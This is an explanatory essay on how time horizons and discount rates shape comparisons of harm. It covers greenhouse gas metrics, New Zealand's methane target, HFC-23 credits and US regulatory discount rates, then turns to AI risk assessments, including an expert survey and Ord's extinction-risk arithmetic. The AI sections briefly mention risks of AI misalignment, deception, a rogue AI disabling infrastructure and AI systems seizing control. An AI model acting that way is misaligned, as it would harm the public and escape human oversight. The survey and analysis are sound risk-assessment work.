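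New Zealand instead has a "split gas" policy. It aims for net zero by 2050 for every greenhouse gas except biogenic methane, the kind that livestock and landfills give off. Biogenic methane has its own target, originally set in 2019 as a cut of 24% to 47% below 2017 levels by 2050. Neither target requires converting biogenic methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

In 2025 the New Zealand government lowered its 2050 methane target to a cut of 14% to 24%, so the old minimum became the new maximum. Parliament put the *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* through all three readings on one day in December. According to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government resets 2050 biogenic methane target* (2025), the interim target of a 10% cut by 2030 did not change. A farm sector that meets it could therefore reach the new minimum by cutting only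 four more percentage points over the following twenty years.

The new range came after the government appointed a panel to work out how far methane had to fall for New Zealand to cause "no additional warming" compared with 2017. Because methane from a steady herd eventually levels off in the atmosphere, a slight fall in emissions each year can be enough to keep the warming it causes roughly constant. The 2025 act also requires another review by the end of 2040, which must consider what it would take for the country's biogenic methane to cause no additional warming.

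The government also gave economic reasons, calling a 47% cut unrealistic and saying it would create economic uncertainty, risk worsening land-use change and possibly raise food production costs. James Renwick, a climate scientist who sat on New Zealand's independent Climate Change Commission until 2024, quotes these reasons and rejects the policy in *A 'lack of ambition' over livestock emissions targets*. The commission had advised a stronger target of at least 35% to 47%, because the world was not on track to limit warming to 1.5°C and other countries were already doing more. The commission also rejected the "no additional warming" approach, which farm lobby groups had promoted.

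Renwick argues that the new target falls short of the "highest possible ambition" the Paris Agreement asks for, and could cause trouble under the country's trade agreement with the European Union. The new target also shifts some of the work of dealing with emissions to other people. The commission estimates that each percentage point taken off the methane target leaves up to 44 million tonnes of carbon emissions to offset through tree planting, foreign credits or deeper cuts in sectors such as transport. If that estimate holds across the range, lowering the minimum from 24% to 14% would leave up to 440 million tonnes to offset.

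The government's principle is more defensible than its critics usually allow. Net zero for carbon dioxide also requires a country only to stop adding warming, not to undo the warming it has already caused. Someone who accepts that standard for a power station can reasonably ask why a dairy farm should face a stricter one. The difference is that deep cuts in methane emissions can cool the climate, while carbon dioxide would have to be removed from the air to have the same effect.

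The weaker part of the principle is its starting point. "No additional warming" does not count warming from the 2017 level of methane. A country that already had a large herd that year can keep most of it and report no additional warming, while a country that builds up an identical herd afterwards would have to report all the warming it causes, even though the two herds heat the planet equally. New Zealand avoided the choice between 20 and 100 years, but its principle still needed a baseline year, which similarly determines which harm counts.

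### HFC-23 and the price of a very high exchange rate

The disputes in New York and New Zealand were mostly about methane, but the strangest results under Kyoto came from HFC-23, a little-known waste gas from factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism let industrialised countries meet part of their limits by paying for cuts in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it prevented. One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a project earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned, at very little cost.

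Michael Wara's *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for these credits, although capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factory owners could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. The mechanism's rules allowed credits for waste gas only up to 3% of a plant's refrigerant output. Even at that limit, each tonne of refrigerant brought about 350 credits, or €3,500 at €10 per credit.

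Destroying waste gas earned so much money that some plant owners had a reason to produce more of it. Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that two plants generated less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) later found that plants in Russia, under a related Kyoto scheme, increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from May 2013.

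The 100-year horizon had little to do with how profitable it was to destroy HFC-23. The gas stays in the air for more than two centuries, and the IPCC's 1995 estimates of its global warming potential were 9,100 over 20 years, 11,700 over 100 and 9,800 over 500. Destroying it would have been very profitable under any of these values.

The exchange rate was not wrong as physics either, and it was a reasonable guide to which gas to destroy first. Where the factory would otherwise have vented the gas, destroying it prevented a great deal of warming, and the market was designed to find the cheapest cuts first. The mistake was to use the exchange rate to set payments as well, so that every seller received the same price per tonne whatever the cut cost. By Wara's estimates, a fund that covered the factories' actual costs would have destroyed the same gas for about 2% of the money, and it would have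 given owners no reason to produce more.

### Why the horizon matters so little in the models

Economists who test these metrics in computer models of the world economy have found that switching between them has surprisingly small effects. Sarofim and Giordano describe an experiment in which van den Berg and colleagues used one such model to find the cheapest way to hold total forcing to 3.5 watts per square metre in 2100 under GWP20, GWP100 and GWP500. Costs under GWP20 and GWP100 were within 4% of each other, and costs under GWP500 were 18% higher. Other modelling teams have also concluded that moving away from GWP100 for methane has only small effects on costs and climate outcomes.

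Sarofim and Giordano attribute much of this to the cost of methane cuts. In the models, some cuts are very cheap, probably those such as repairing leaks in oil and gas equipment or burning landfill gas for energy. Others are very expensive, mainly those that reduce methane from cattle digestion, and few fall in between.

Suppose the price of carbon dioxide is $50 a tonne. Preventing one tonne of methane is then worth $1,400 under GWP100 and $4,200 under GWP20. Under both metrics, a repair that costs $1,000 per tonne of methane is worth making, while a change to cattle feed that costs $10,000 per tonne is not. The choice between them affects only cuts that cost between $1,400 and $4,200 per tonne, so if the model has hardly any of those, the two metrics lead to nearly the same plan. Under GWP500, preventing the same tonne is worth about $400, so the $1,000 repair is no longer worth making.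 Losing cheap cuts like this would help explain why GWP500 came out clearly worse.

The 4% figure comes from an experiment that ended in 2100. Sarofim and Giordano point out that this cutoff hides some of the benefits of a long horizon, especially from cuts made late in the century. Models of this type also often discount future costs at 5% a year, which makes expensive action late in the century look cheap today.

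Changing the metric mattered much less in the models than in New York for a more basic reason. Every run in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment had to reach the same forcing in 2100, so the metric could change only the mix of gases people cut along the way. If it undervalued methane, the model made up the difference with more carbon dioxide cuts. New York's limits were percentages of a total calculated with the metric, so a new metric changed the amount of climate protection the law required. A horizon matters much less when something outside the metric, such as a temperature limit, fixes the goal.

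Large transfers between people could occur even if total cost differs by only 4%. Under GWP20 a dairy farmer pays more for the same herd and a cement maker may pay less for the same kiln, and the two changes can nearly cancel in a global total. A dispute like New Zealand's is mostly about who pays. Sarofim and Giordano caution that models may not fully capture these shifts in who pays, or the obstacles that stop people from making emissions cuts that look profitable on paper.

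## The value judgments inside a time horizon

A government that adopts GWP100 has decided how much harm in 2090 matters compared with harm today, even if nobody discussed the question. The decision is easy to miss because GWP contains no discount rate. But *Physico-Economic Evaluation of Climate Metrics* (Deuber, Luderer and Edenhofer, 2013) points out that choosing a horizon is a normative decision, just as choosing a discount rate is. Lashof and Ahuja's original 1990 version of GWP did use a discount rate.

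Tol and colleagues describe how a person who thinks discounting is unethical could set the discount rate at zero, then stop counting harm at year H because the far future is too uncertain. That person still gives less weight to later harm. We can measure how much less by finding the discount rate that would produce the same answer.

### From a horizon to a discount rate

Sarofim and Giordano did this for methane and carbon dioxide in six steps:

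1. They add 28.3 million tonnes of methane to the air in 2011, on top of a standard scenario for future emissions. In a separate run they add the same mass of carbon dioxide.
2. They calculate how much each release changes radiative forcing, and then temperature, in every later year.
3. They convert warming into economic damage. In the central case, damage is a share of world output that rises with the square of the warming, so doubling the warming quadruples the share lost.
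4. They discount each year's damage to the present and add up the results to the year 2500. They repeat this for rates between 0.5% and 15%.
5. They divide methane's total by carbon dioxide's. This gives the global damage potential, the fuller measure that GWP simplifies.
6. They find the horizon at which methane's GWP equals that ratio.

Sarofim and Giordano ran the calculation with 972 combinations of assumptions about emissions, economic growth, the climate and damage. The table gives the medians and the ranges that contain the middle half of the results.

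| Starting point | Median match | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year horizon | 12.6% a year | 11.1% to 14.6% |
| 100-year horizon | 3.3% a year | 2.7% to 4.1% |
| 7% discount rate | 38 years | 32 to 47 years |
| 3% discount rate | 118 years | 84 to 171 years |

At an annual discount rate of 12.6%, harm loses half its weight about every six years, and harm in year 20 has 9% of the weight of harm today. At 3.3%, harm in year 20 keeps 52% of its weight and harm in year 100 keeps 4%.

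Sarofim and Giordano conclude that 100 years is a reasonable horizon for anyone who accepts a discount rate of about 3%, while the 20 years used in GWP20 implies a higher rate than any published climate analysis had used. This is a problem for people who defend GWP20 as a neutral choice, but less so for those who worry about the speed of warming, since faster warming gives ecosystems and farmers less time to adapt. When they added damage from the speed of warming and assumed low future emissions, the horizon that matches a 3% rate fell to 54 years.

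Much of the 3.3% discount rate offsets economic growth rather than reflecting less concern for people born later. In the central case, the world economy grows by about 2.5% a year this century, and the damage grows with it because it is a share of output. When Sarofim and Giordano held GDP constant, the rate that matches GWP100 fell to 1.2% (1.0% to 1.9%). The 3.3% rate therefore applies to harm measured in money in a growing economy, and an assessor who counts deaths should not use it.

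Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, derived the match differently and tested it with a newer climate model. They also found about 3% for the 100-year horizon, but "7% (or greater)" for the 20-year one. The 12.6% figure is consistent with that minimum, but the two results still seem far apart, partly because high discount rates are hard to estimate precisely. By the GWP formula, a tonne of methane is worth about 23 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 118 years, 55 at 38 years and 80 at 20 years. Sarofim and Giordano matched these horizons to rates of 3%, 7% and 12.6%, so methane's value rises by about 8 tonnes per percentage point between the first two rates, but by less than 5 between the last two. If two models disagree by 10% about methane's relative damage near the top of that range, their matching rates differ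 by almost two points. Different assumptions about economic growth, the input that affected Sarofim and Giordano's results most, may explain some of the rest.

These matches between horizons and discount rates also apply only to methane. At a 3% rate, no horizon gives nitrous oxide or HFC-23 a GWP high enough to reflect its share of the damage, and GWP100 undervalues HFC-23 by about 30%. For a constant harm, a 100-year horizon matches a 1% rate rather than methane's 3.3%, and a ten-year horizon matches 10%, so no single table can convert horizons into discount rates for every harm.

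### What a discount rate is made of

Most economists explain a discount rate with a formula derived from the work of Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and economist who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, or impatience, which is how much less a benefit or harm counts simply because it comes later. The economy's growth rate is g, and η (eta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Another reason to discount future harm is that there may be nobody alive to suffer it. Economists often include that chance in ρ, although it has nothing to do with impatience.

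The table breaks down three prominent rates. The figures for Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government and for the economist William Nordhaus's 2007 reply come from an essay on the social cost of carbon published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The British figures come from Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

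| | ρ | η × g | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| UK government | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

If climate change would cause $100 trillion of damage in 100 years, preventing that damage would be worth up to $25 trillion today at Stern's discount rate, but less than $0.5 trillion at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus attributed their different policy conclusions to the discount rate rather than to climate science.

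### Impatience

Ramsey called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit developed the argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argued that each of the usual reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the greater wealth of later generations, justifies giving less weight to some future harms, but never just because they happen later. If later people will be richer, for example, we can take their wealth into account directly.

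Small discount rates also have extreme effects over long periods. With no economic growth, a rate of 1.5% makes a person's well-being in 50 years count for less than half as much as ours today, and in 300 years for about 1% as much. Ord calculates in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that at 1% a year, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than one year of the same damage today.

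The best-known argument for some impatience is that, without it, people might have to sacrifice too much for the future. If investments earn a positive return and the future has no end, each generation can do more good by consuming less and leaving more to its successors. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that, under certain assumptions, a rate of zero can require a society to put off its consumption forever. This persuaded the economist Kenneth Arrow to support a positive rate. Cowen and Parfit replied that if there is a limit to what a generation must give up, we should state that limit rather than pretend that later suffering is less bad. Their reply seems right for a harm metric, which should measure how bad a harm is, separately from how much people must give up to prevent it.

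Another defence appeals to special relationships. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn argued in 2007 that parents may care more about their children than about strangers, so people may also care less about descendants the more distant they are. This is a better reason for giving distant descendants less than for harming them because, as Cowen and Parfit pointed out, putting your own children first does not entitle you to seriously harm someone else's.

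Nordhaus objected that Stern was imposing the ethics of a few experts on everyone, and preferred a rate that fits how people actually save and invest. However, market interest rates reflect how people trade off money within their own lives, and nobody born in 2100 invests in today's markets. Poor people are also largely missing, since they have little to invest, and they tend to put more weight on immediate needs. The Cato Institute essay concludes that these two omissions bias the rate in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether a market rate is too high or too low.

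### Growth in wealth

One argument for discounting future losses is that growth will make people richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. At 2% growth, average income doubles in about 35 years, so losing a dollar then would hurt about half as much. A stronger concern for equality makes this discount larger, because it means asking poorer people today to pay less to benefit richer people later.

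The argument applies to losses of money, but a death in 2060 is no less bad if the victim had a higher income than people have now. The harm might also fall on people who stay poor while average income rises.

Income may also shrink. If it falls by 1% a year, η is 1 and ρ is 0.1%, the discount rate is −0.9%, and a dollar of harm in year 50 counts for about 1.6 times as much as a dollar today. This matters for AI harms that accumulate, such as a gradual loss of trust in institutions, because the harm could lower the growth rate that an assessor uses to discount it.

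When η is 1 and damage is a constant share of a growing economy, growth cancels out. Later losses are larger in dollars, but each dollar matters proportionally less, so only ρ remains. Leaving population growth aside, someone who makes these assumptions and uses GWP100 is therefore acting as if ρ were about Sarofim and Giordano's 1.2% a year. That is much closer to Nordhaus's value than to Stern's.

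### The chance that nobody is there

Stern justified his 0.1% entirely by the risk that humanity might not survive, which amounts to about a 10% chance of extinction in a century. The British Treasury's guidance has attributed one percentage point of its 1.5% to the risk of upheavals severe enough to wipe out a project's benefits, which would add up to a 63% chance over 100 years. Both figures are judgments about the future, though they are part of rates that look like technical settings.

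Even critics of discounting for impatience accept that a harm counts for less if it is less likely to happen. Cowen and Parfit objected only to using time as a stand-in for that likelihood, since a later harm may not be a less likely one. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year for the next 20 years, while people learn to handle a dangerous technology, and almost zero afterward, the chance that people are still alive falls to 67% by year 20 and stays close to that. A constant 2% discount rate would instead reduce the weight of harm in year 100 to 13%, about a fifth of the 67% it should get.

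Using the metric to compare extinction risks adds a further complication. A policy that reduces extinction risk also makes later people more likely to exist, which increases the weight of every later harm. An assessor who fixes the discount rate in advance will miss part of the policy's benefit.

Economists agree more about the overall discount rate than about its parts. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts and found a median recommended long-term rate of 2%. Although answers ran from 0% to 10%, 92% of respondents were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Two experts can therefore both recommend 2% while disagreeing about whether later lives matter less, and that disagreement would show if they had to compare deaths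 instead of dollars.

### How health researchers stopped discounting

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. A death this year counts for all the years the person would otherwise have lived, so a metric with a one-year event window can have a consequence window of 80 years or more.

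The first versions of the Global Burden of Disease study discounted future years of healthy life at 3% a year. They also used age weights, which valued a year of young adult life more than a year of childhood or old age. In the 2010 edition, published in 2012, the researchers dropped both after consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. By then they treated the DALY as a measure of lost health, separate from how much society values health at different ages or dates.

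The effect on priorities can be large. Suppose one programme would save a newborn who would live to 80, and another would save two 60-year-olds who would each live another 25 years. The table shows the years of life each programme would save, without age weights.

| | 3% discount rate | No discounting |
|---|---|---|
| One newborn | 30 | 80 |
| Two 60-year-olds | 35 | 50 |

With discounting, saving the two older people ranks first. Without it, the newborn does. No new medical evidence is involved in the change.

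Christopher Murray, who led the development of the DALY, had defended discounting with an argument similar to Koopmans's. If later years count fully, the benefits of eradicating a disease never end, so it would seem right to spend the whole health budget on research and eradication. Economists still commonly discount DALYs at 3% when they compare the costs of health programmes. The change therefore separated measuring lost health from deciding what to fund, and the dispute over discounting continues in funding decisions.

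### How the US government changed its rate and changed it back

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and reviews regulations, has also revised its judgment about the future more than once. Its guidance to agencies on weighing a rule's costs and benefits is called Circular A-4.

| Date | Default discount rates for regulations |
|---|---|
| Before 1992 | 10% |
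| 1992 | 7% |
| 2003 | 3% and 7% |
| April 2023 (draft) | 1.7% |
| November 2023 | 2.0%, falling to 1.1% for effects from 2164 |
| February 2025 | 3% and 7% again |

In the 2003 version, the 3% rate is for rules that mainly affect consumers and the 7% rate is for rules that affect business investment. OMB based the 3% on the return on government bonds, after inflation, over the previous 30 years. That return had fallen by 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the final revision dropped the 7% rate and introduced lower rates for effects in the distant future.

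The reason for using a discount rate that falls over time is uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose experts are evenly split between 1% and 5%. Harm in year 100 has a weight of 0.37 at the lower rate and 0.01 at the higher one, for an average of 0.19. A constant rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint, would give the same weight. The further in the future the harm is, the closer this equivalent constant rate gets to the lowest plausible rate.

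The 2023 changes were contentious. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the discount rate rose from 1.7% in the draft to 2.0% in the final version. The draft figure was sensitive to the choice of averaging period. The average return on government bonds was about 2% for 1991 to 2020 and 1.7% for 1993 to 2022, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Comments on Updates to Circular A-4 and A-94*. It is hard to believe that Americans' concern for the future changed that much when the period moved by two years. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, objected that the central bank had deliberately held interest rates down during part of the period. He suggested a default of 3%, with 2% as a lower value and 4% or 5% as an upper one. Another reviewer reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most reviewers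 thought the main changes to the discount rate were ill-advised.

Broughel (2023), in comments published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, criticised both the old method and the new one. He argued that taking a rate from market data makes an ethical question look like a scientific one. This criticism holds whichever rate one prefers, because even if OMB measured bond returns perfectly, it would still have to decide whether they are the right basis for weighing harm to future people.

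In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so on 12 February. Its list of memoranda includes no later change to Circular A-4 up to late June 2026, so on that record the 3% and 7% rates apply. In March 2026 OMB published new rates under the related Circular A-94 for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but it states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency has passed the older rates on to its staff, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

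The reversal could change which rules pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose a safety rule costs $50 billion today and prevents $100 billion of harm 30 years from now. At a 2% discount rate, that harm is worth $55 billion today, so the rule passes. At 3% it is worth $41 billion and at 7% only $13 billion, so the rule fails at both rates. An analyst using a 25-year horizon would not count the benefit at all.

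### Comparisons that no discount rate can change

If one harm is always twice as large as another, it will be twice as bad under any time horizon or discount rate, so their ranking won't change. This is roughly why nitrous oxide's GWP is the same at 20 and 100 years. Over that period, it leaves the air at a rate similar enough to carbon dioxide's. The same would hold for two ongoing AI harms, such as wrongly refused loans and wrongly refused job interviews. Their ranking depends on how many refused loans count as equal to one refused interview, which the choice of horizon or discount rate doesn't settle.

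Ord found a less obvious case while reading *The AI Dilemma*, a paper in which the economist Charles Jones asks when the economic gains from advanced AI would justify a risk of extinction. Jones's main model includes a rate of pure time preference, but it cancels out. Ord shows that this happens much more generally. Let u(t) be the average quality of life in year t, n(t) the number of people alive, and d(t) the weight given to that year. The value of the future is then:

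V = ∫ u(t) × n(t) × d(t) dt

Suppose a technology would multiply the quality of life by k in every future year, so that the value of the future becomes k × V. If humanity survives the technology's arrival with probability s and otherwise goes extinct, the expected value is s × k × V. Taking the risk is better than refusing it if s × k × V is greater than V, or equivalently if s is greater than 1/k. The weights d(t) don't affect this threshold, because they are part of V, which cancels.

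A technology that made life twice as good would therefore be worth up to a 50% risk of extinction, and one that made it ten times as good would be worth up to 90%, whatever the discount rate. Ord finds the second figure disconcerting. He points out that people worried about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, and that accepting a huge risk makes little sense if there is a safer way to get the same benefits.

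The result holds only if the technology improves every year by the same factor, leaves the size of the population unchanged, and does not alter the pattern of later extinction risks. The total value must also be finite. The result is the same whether one adds up everyone's well-being or averages it, because n(t) cancels too.

A reader replied that most of the AI risk they expect comes from AI systems or a small group of people seizing control, rather than from extinction. The discount rate can still cancel out in this case. If the future after a takeover had a fifth of the value of the present path in every year, a technology that doubled the quality of life would be worth the risk whenever the chance of avoiding a takeover was above 44%, instead of the 50% needed when the risk is extinction. The discount rate would matter again if that future started out well and then got worse.

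Ord acknowledges that discounting matters again when the choice is about delay. Suppose the technology that doubles the quality of life carries a 10% risk of extinction when people adopt it, and waiting ten years would make it safer. Assume the quality of life and the population would otherwise stay constant. The table shows how far the risk must fall for the wait to be worthwhile.

| Pure rate of time preference | Risk after ten years must be below |
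|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | No reduction is enough |

At a discount rate of 0.1%, close to Stern's, a slight gain in safety justifies waiting ten years to adopt the technology. At 3%, adopting it now is better even if waiting would remove the risk completely, because the benefits lost over those ten years outweigh a one-in-ten chance of losing all later benefits.

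## The time horizons used in AI risk assessments

People who assess AI risks rarely state a discount rate, but every assessment stops counting somewhere. The table shows where the main kinds stop.

| Kind of assessment | What it counts | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Harm that somebody has already reported | Today |
| Expert survey | How bad experts expect each risk to be | Two, five or ten years ahead |
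| National risk register | Sudden events that need an emergency response | Two or five years ahead in the UK |
| Company safety framework or AI safety law | Whether a model could cause a catastrophe in a single event | No stated date |
| Long-range forecast | The chance of very large disasters | Often 2100 |

### Harm that has already happened

An incident database collects reports of harm, or near misses, from AI systems already in use. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, draws largely on news stories. Its users don't have to rely on forecasts, but any harm that has never happened counts as zero, even if it is likely to happen next year.

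Ranking AI risks by recorded incidents can seriously underrate sudden harms. Suppose AI creates a 1% yearly chance of a deadly epidemic. After ten years, there is still about a 90% chance that no such epidemic has occurred, in which case the ranking would put this risk last.

Accumulating harms are hard to record in an incident database because each entry needs a dated event. A database can list a forged video of a politician, but not the slow loss of trust in news that thousands of such videos contribute to. Databases work best for ongoing harms that happen in separate, visible incidents, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. Last year's rate of such incidents is a fair guide to next year's, though it will be an underestimate if more people use the technology.

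### A survey of 24 risks up to 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI would do by September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

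The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier frameworks.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
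| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Social, economic and environmental | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Safety and failures of AI systems | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

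Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 rated lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

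Saeri and colleagues chose five years because they wanted a period short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough to include a jump in AI capabilities or adoption. They thought a three-year window might tie experts too closely to current systems. Ten or fifteen years would have added a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the results more useful for decisions. Advisers and the people who tested the survey agreed.

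These reasons are about what experts can judge well. They don't imply that harm in 2031 matters less than harm in 2030, and Saeri and colleagues don't suggest that it does. But a funder who follows the ranking will act as if harm after September 2030 doesn't matter.

With no new measures, the experts judged these five risks the most severe.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
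|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to AI abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks using AI. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "False information" refers to errors that AI spreads without anyone intending it.

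The order within the top five means little because the mean scores differ by at most 0.05. Even the highest and lowest chances of catastrophe have overlapping uncertainty ranges (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, 8.9% to 18.1% for false information).

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, or about 2% a year if the annual risk is constant. Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Even with mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

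Adding these probabilities would be a mistake because the risks overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

The panel may also be too pessimistic. Specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. I would rely least on the 5% floor, because the average reaches 5% if one expert in ten puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other nine put it at zero. The floor also applies to risks such as toxic content, where a catastrophe by 2030 is hard to picture.

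### When a steady harm becomes a catastrophe

The length of the window also affects what counts as catastrophic. One expert wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". That figure is the $100 billion threshold divided by five, so the expert seems to have added up losses over the whole five-year window.

On that reading, a steady loss counts as a catastrophe once it continues long enough. The loss would have to reach $50 billion a year to cross the threshold in a two-year window, but only $10 billion a year in a ten-year window.

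Other experts had single disasters in mind, such as a rogue AI disabling critical infrastructure. A longer window makes such a disaster more likely but not larger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold. Two experts who both gave fraud a 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore have meant different things, and the average combines their answers.

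### Harm after September 2030

A five-year window leaves out any disaster that starts after September 2030. If experts apply it strictly, it also leaves out later damage from earlier events. For example, by the formula used for GWP, a tonne of carbon dioxide released in September 2028 to power a data centre would have caused less than 4% of its 100-year forcing by September 2030. Yet the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Some probably looked past 2030, or were thinking of faster damage, such as strain on water supplies and power grids.

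Slow social and economic harms are another large omission. If AI starts to displace many workers in 2029, most of the lost income will fall after the window closes. Most of the harm will also fall after the window if a few companies gain power that nobody can later take back. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have found the severity thresholds easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual changes like these.

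Another question in the survey may have let some of the later harm back in. All 272 experts looked at the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Their answers varied widely:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
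| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics and false information ranked among the five most severe risks but not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been swayed by prominent risks outside their own field, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture.

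The written comments suggest that timing also played a part. One expert chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another chose loss of human agency because "all the leverage" for avoiding the worst outcomes might fall within the next five years, even though the worst harm could come later. Bostrom makes the same point in his remark about slow declines.

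Two comments can't explain a gap of 12 places, especially since only specialists rated each risk's severity while everyone chose top concerns. Still, a funder who cares about harm after 2030 should probably look at both lists.

### Three ranks for AI in one survey

The World Economic Forum asked about several periods in the same survey, and AI outcomes received a different rank for each.

| Period | What respondents did | Rank of AI outcomes |
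|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis | 8th |
| Next two years | Scored each risk's severity from 1 to 7 | 30th |
| Next ten years | Scored each risk's severity from 1 to 7 | 5th |

The first rank is not comparable with the other two, so the three ranks do not show that respondents expect AI risk to fall and then rise. For 2026, the World Economic Forum counted votes from 1,302 people, and AI received 4% of them, or about 50. That was enough for eighth place because economic conflict between states and armed conflict together took almost a third of the votes. The rank does not reflect how harmful the other 1,250 or so people thought AI was.

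For the two longer periods, the Forum averaged the severity scores, so respondents who thought AI was harmless lowered its rank. The Forum also asked which crisis was most likely in 2026, but asked how bad each risk would be over the longer periods.

The two-year and ten-year ranks are comparable with each other, but they don't work like GWP20 and GWP100. Respondents gave "geoeconomic confrontation", which covers tariffs, sanctions and similar measures, a lower severity score over ten years than over two. They can't have been adding up harm, because the total up to 2036 includes all the harm up to 2028. They seem to have pictured the world around 2028 and around 2036, so their ten-year ranking is closer to the climate metric that compares temperatures in year 100 than to GWP100.

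Other risks besides AI also ranked higher over ten years than over two. Biodiversity loss rose from 26th to 2nd, and critical change to Earth systems from 24th to 3rd. This fits the Forum's suggestion that respondents see AI harms as still distant.

### Acute and chronic risks in the UK

The UK government assesses sudden and slow risks separately. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. According to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the chance of each non-malicious event, such as an accident or natural hazard, over five years. They use two years for malicious events, such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

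Officials then plot malicious and non-malicious risks on the same grid of likelihood against impact. A non-malicious risk needs a yearly probability of about 1% to reach the 5% to 25% likelihood band, while a malicious one needs about 2.5%. A natural pandemic could therefore be placed in a higher band than one that a terrorist started with AI's help, even if both were equally likely in any year.

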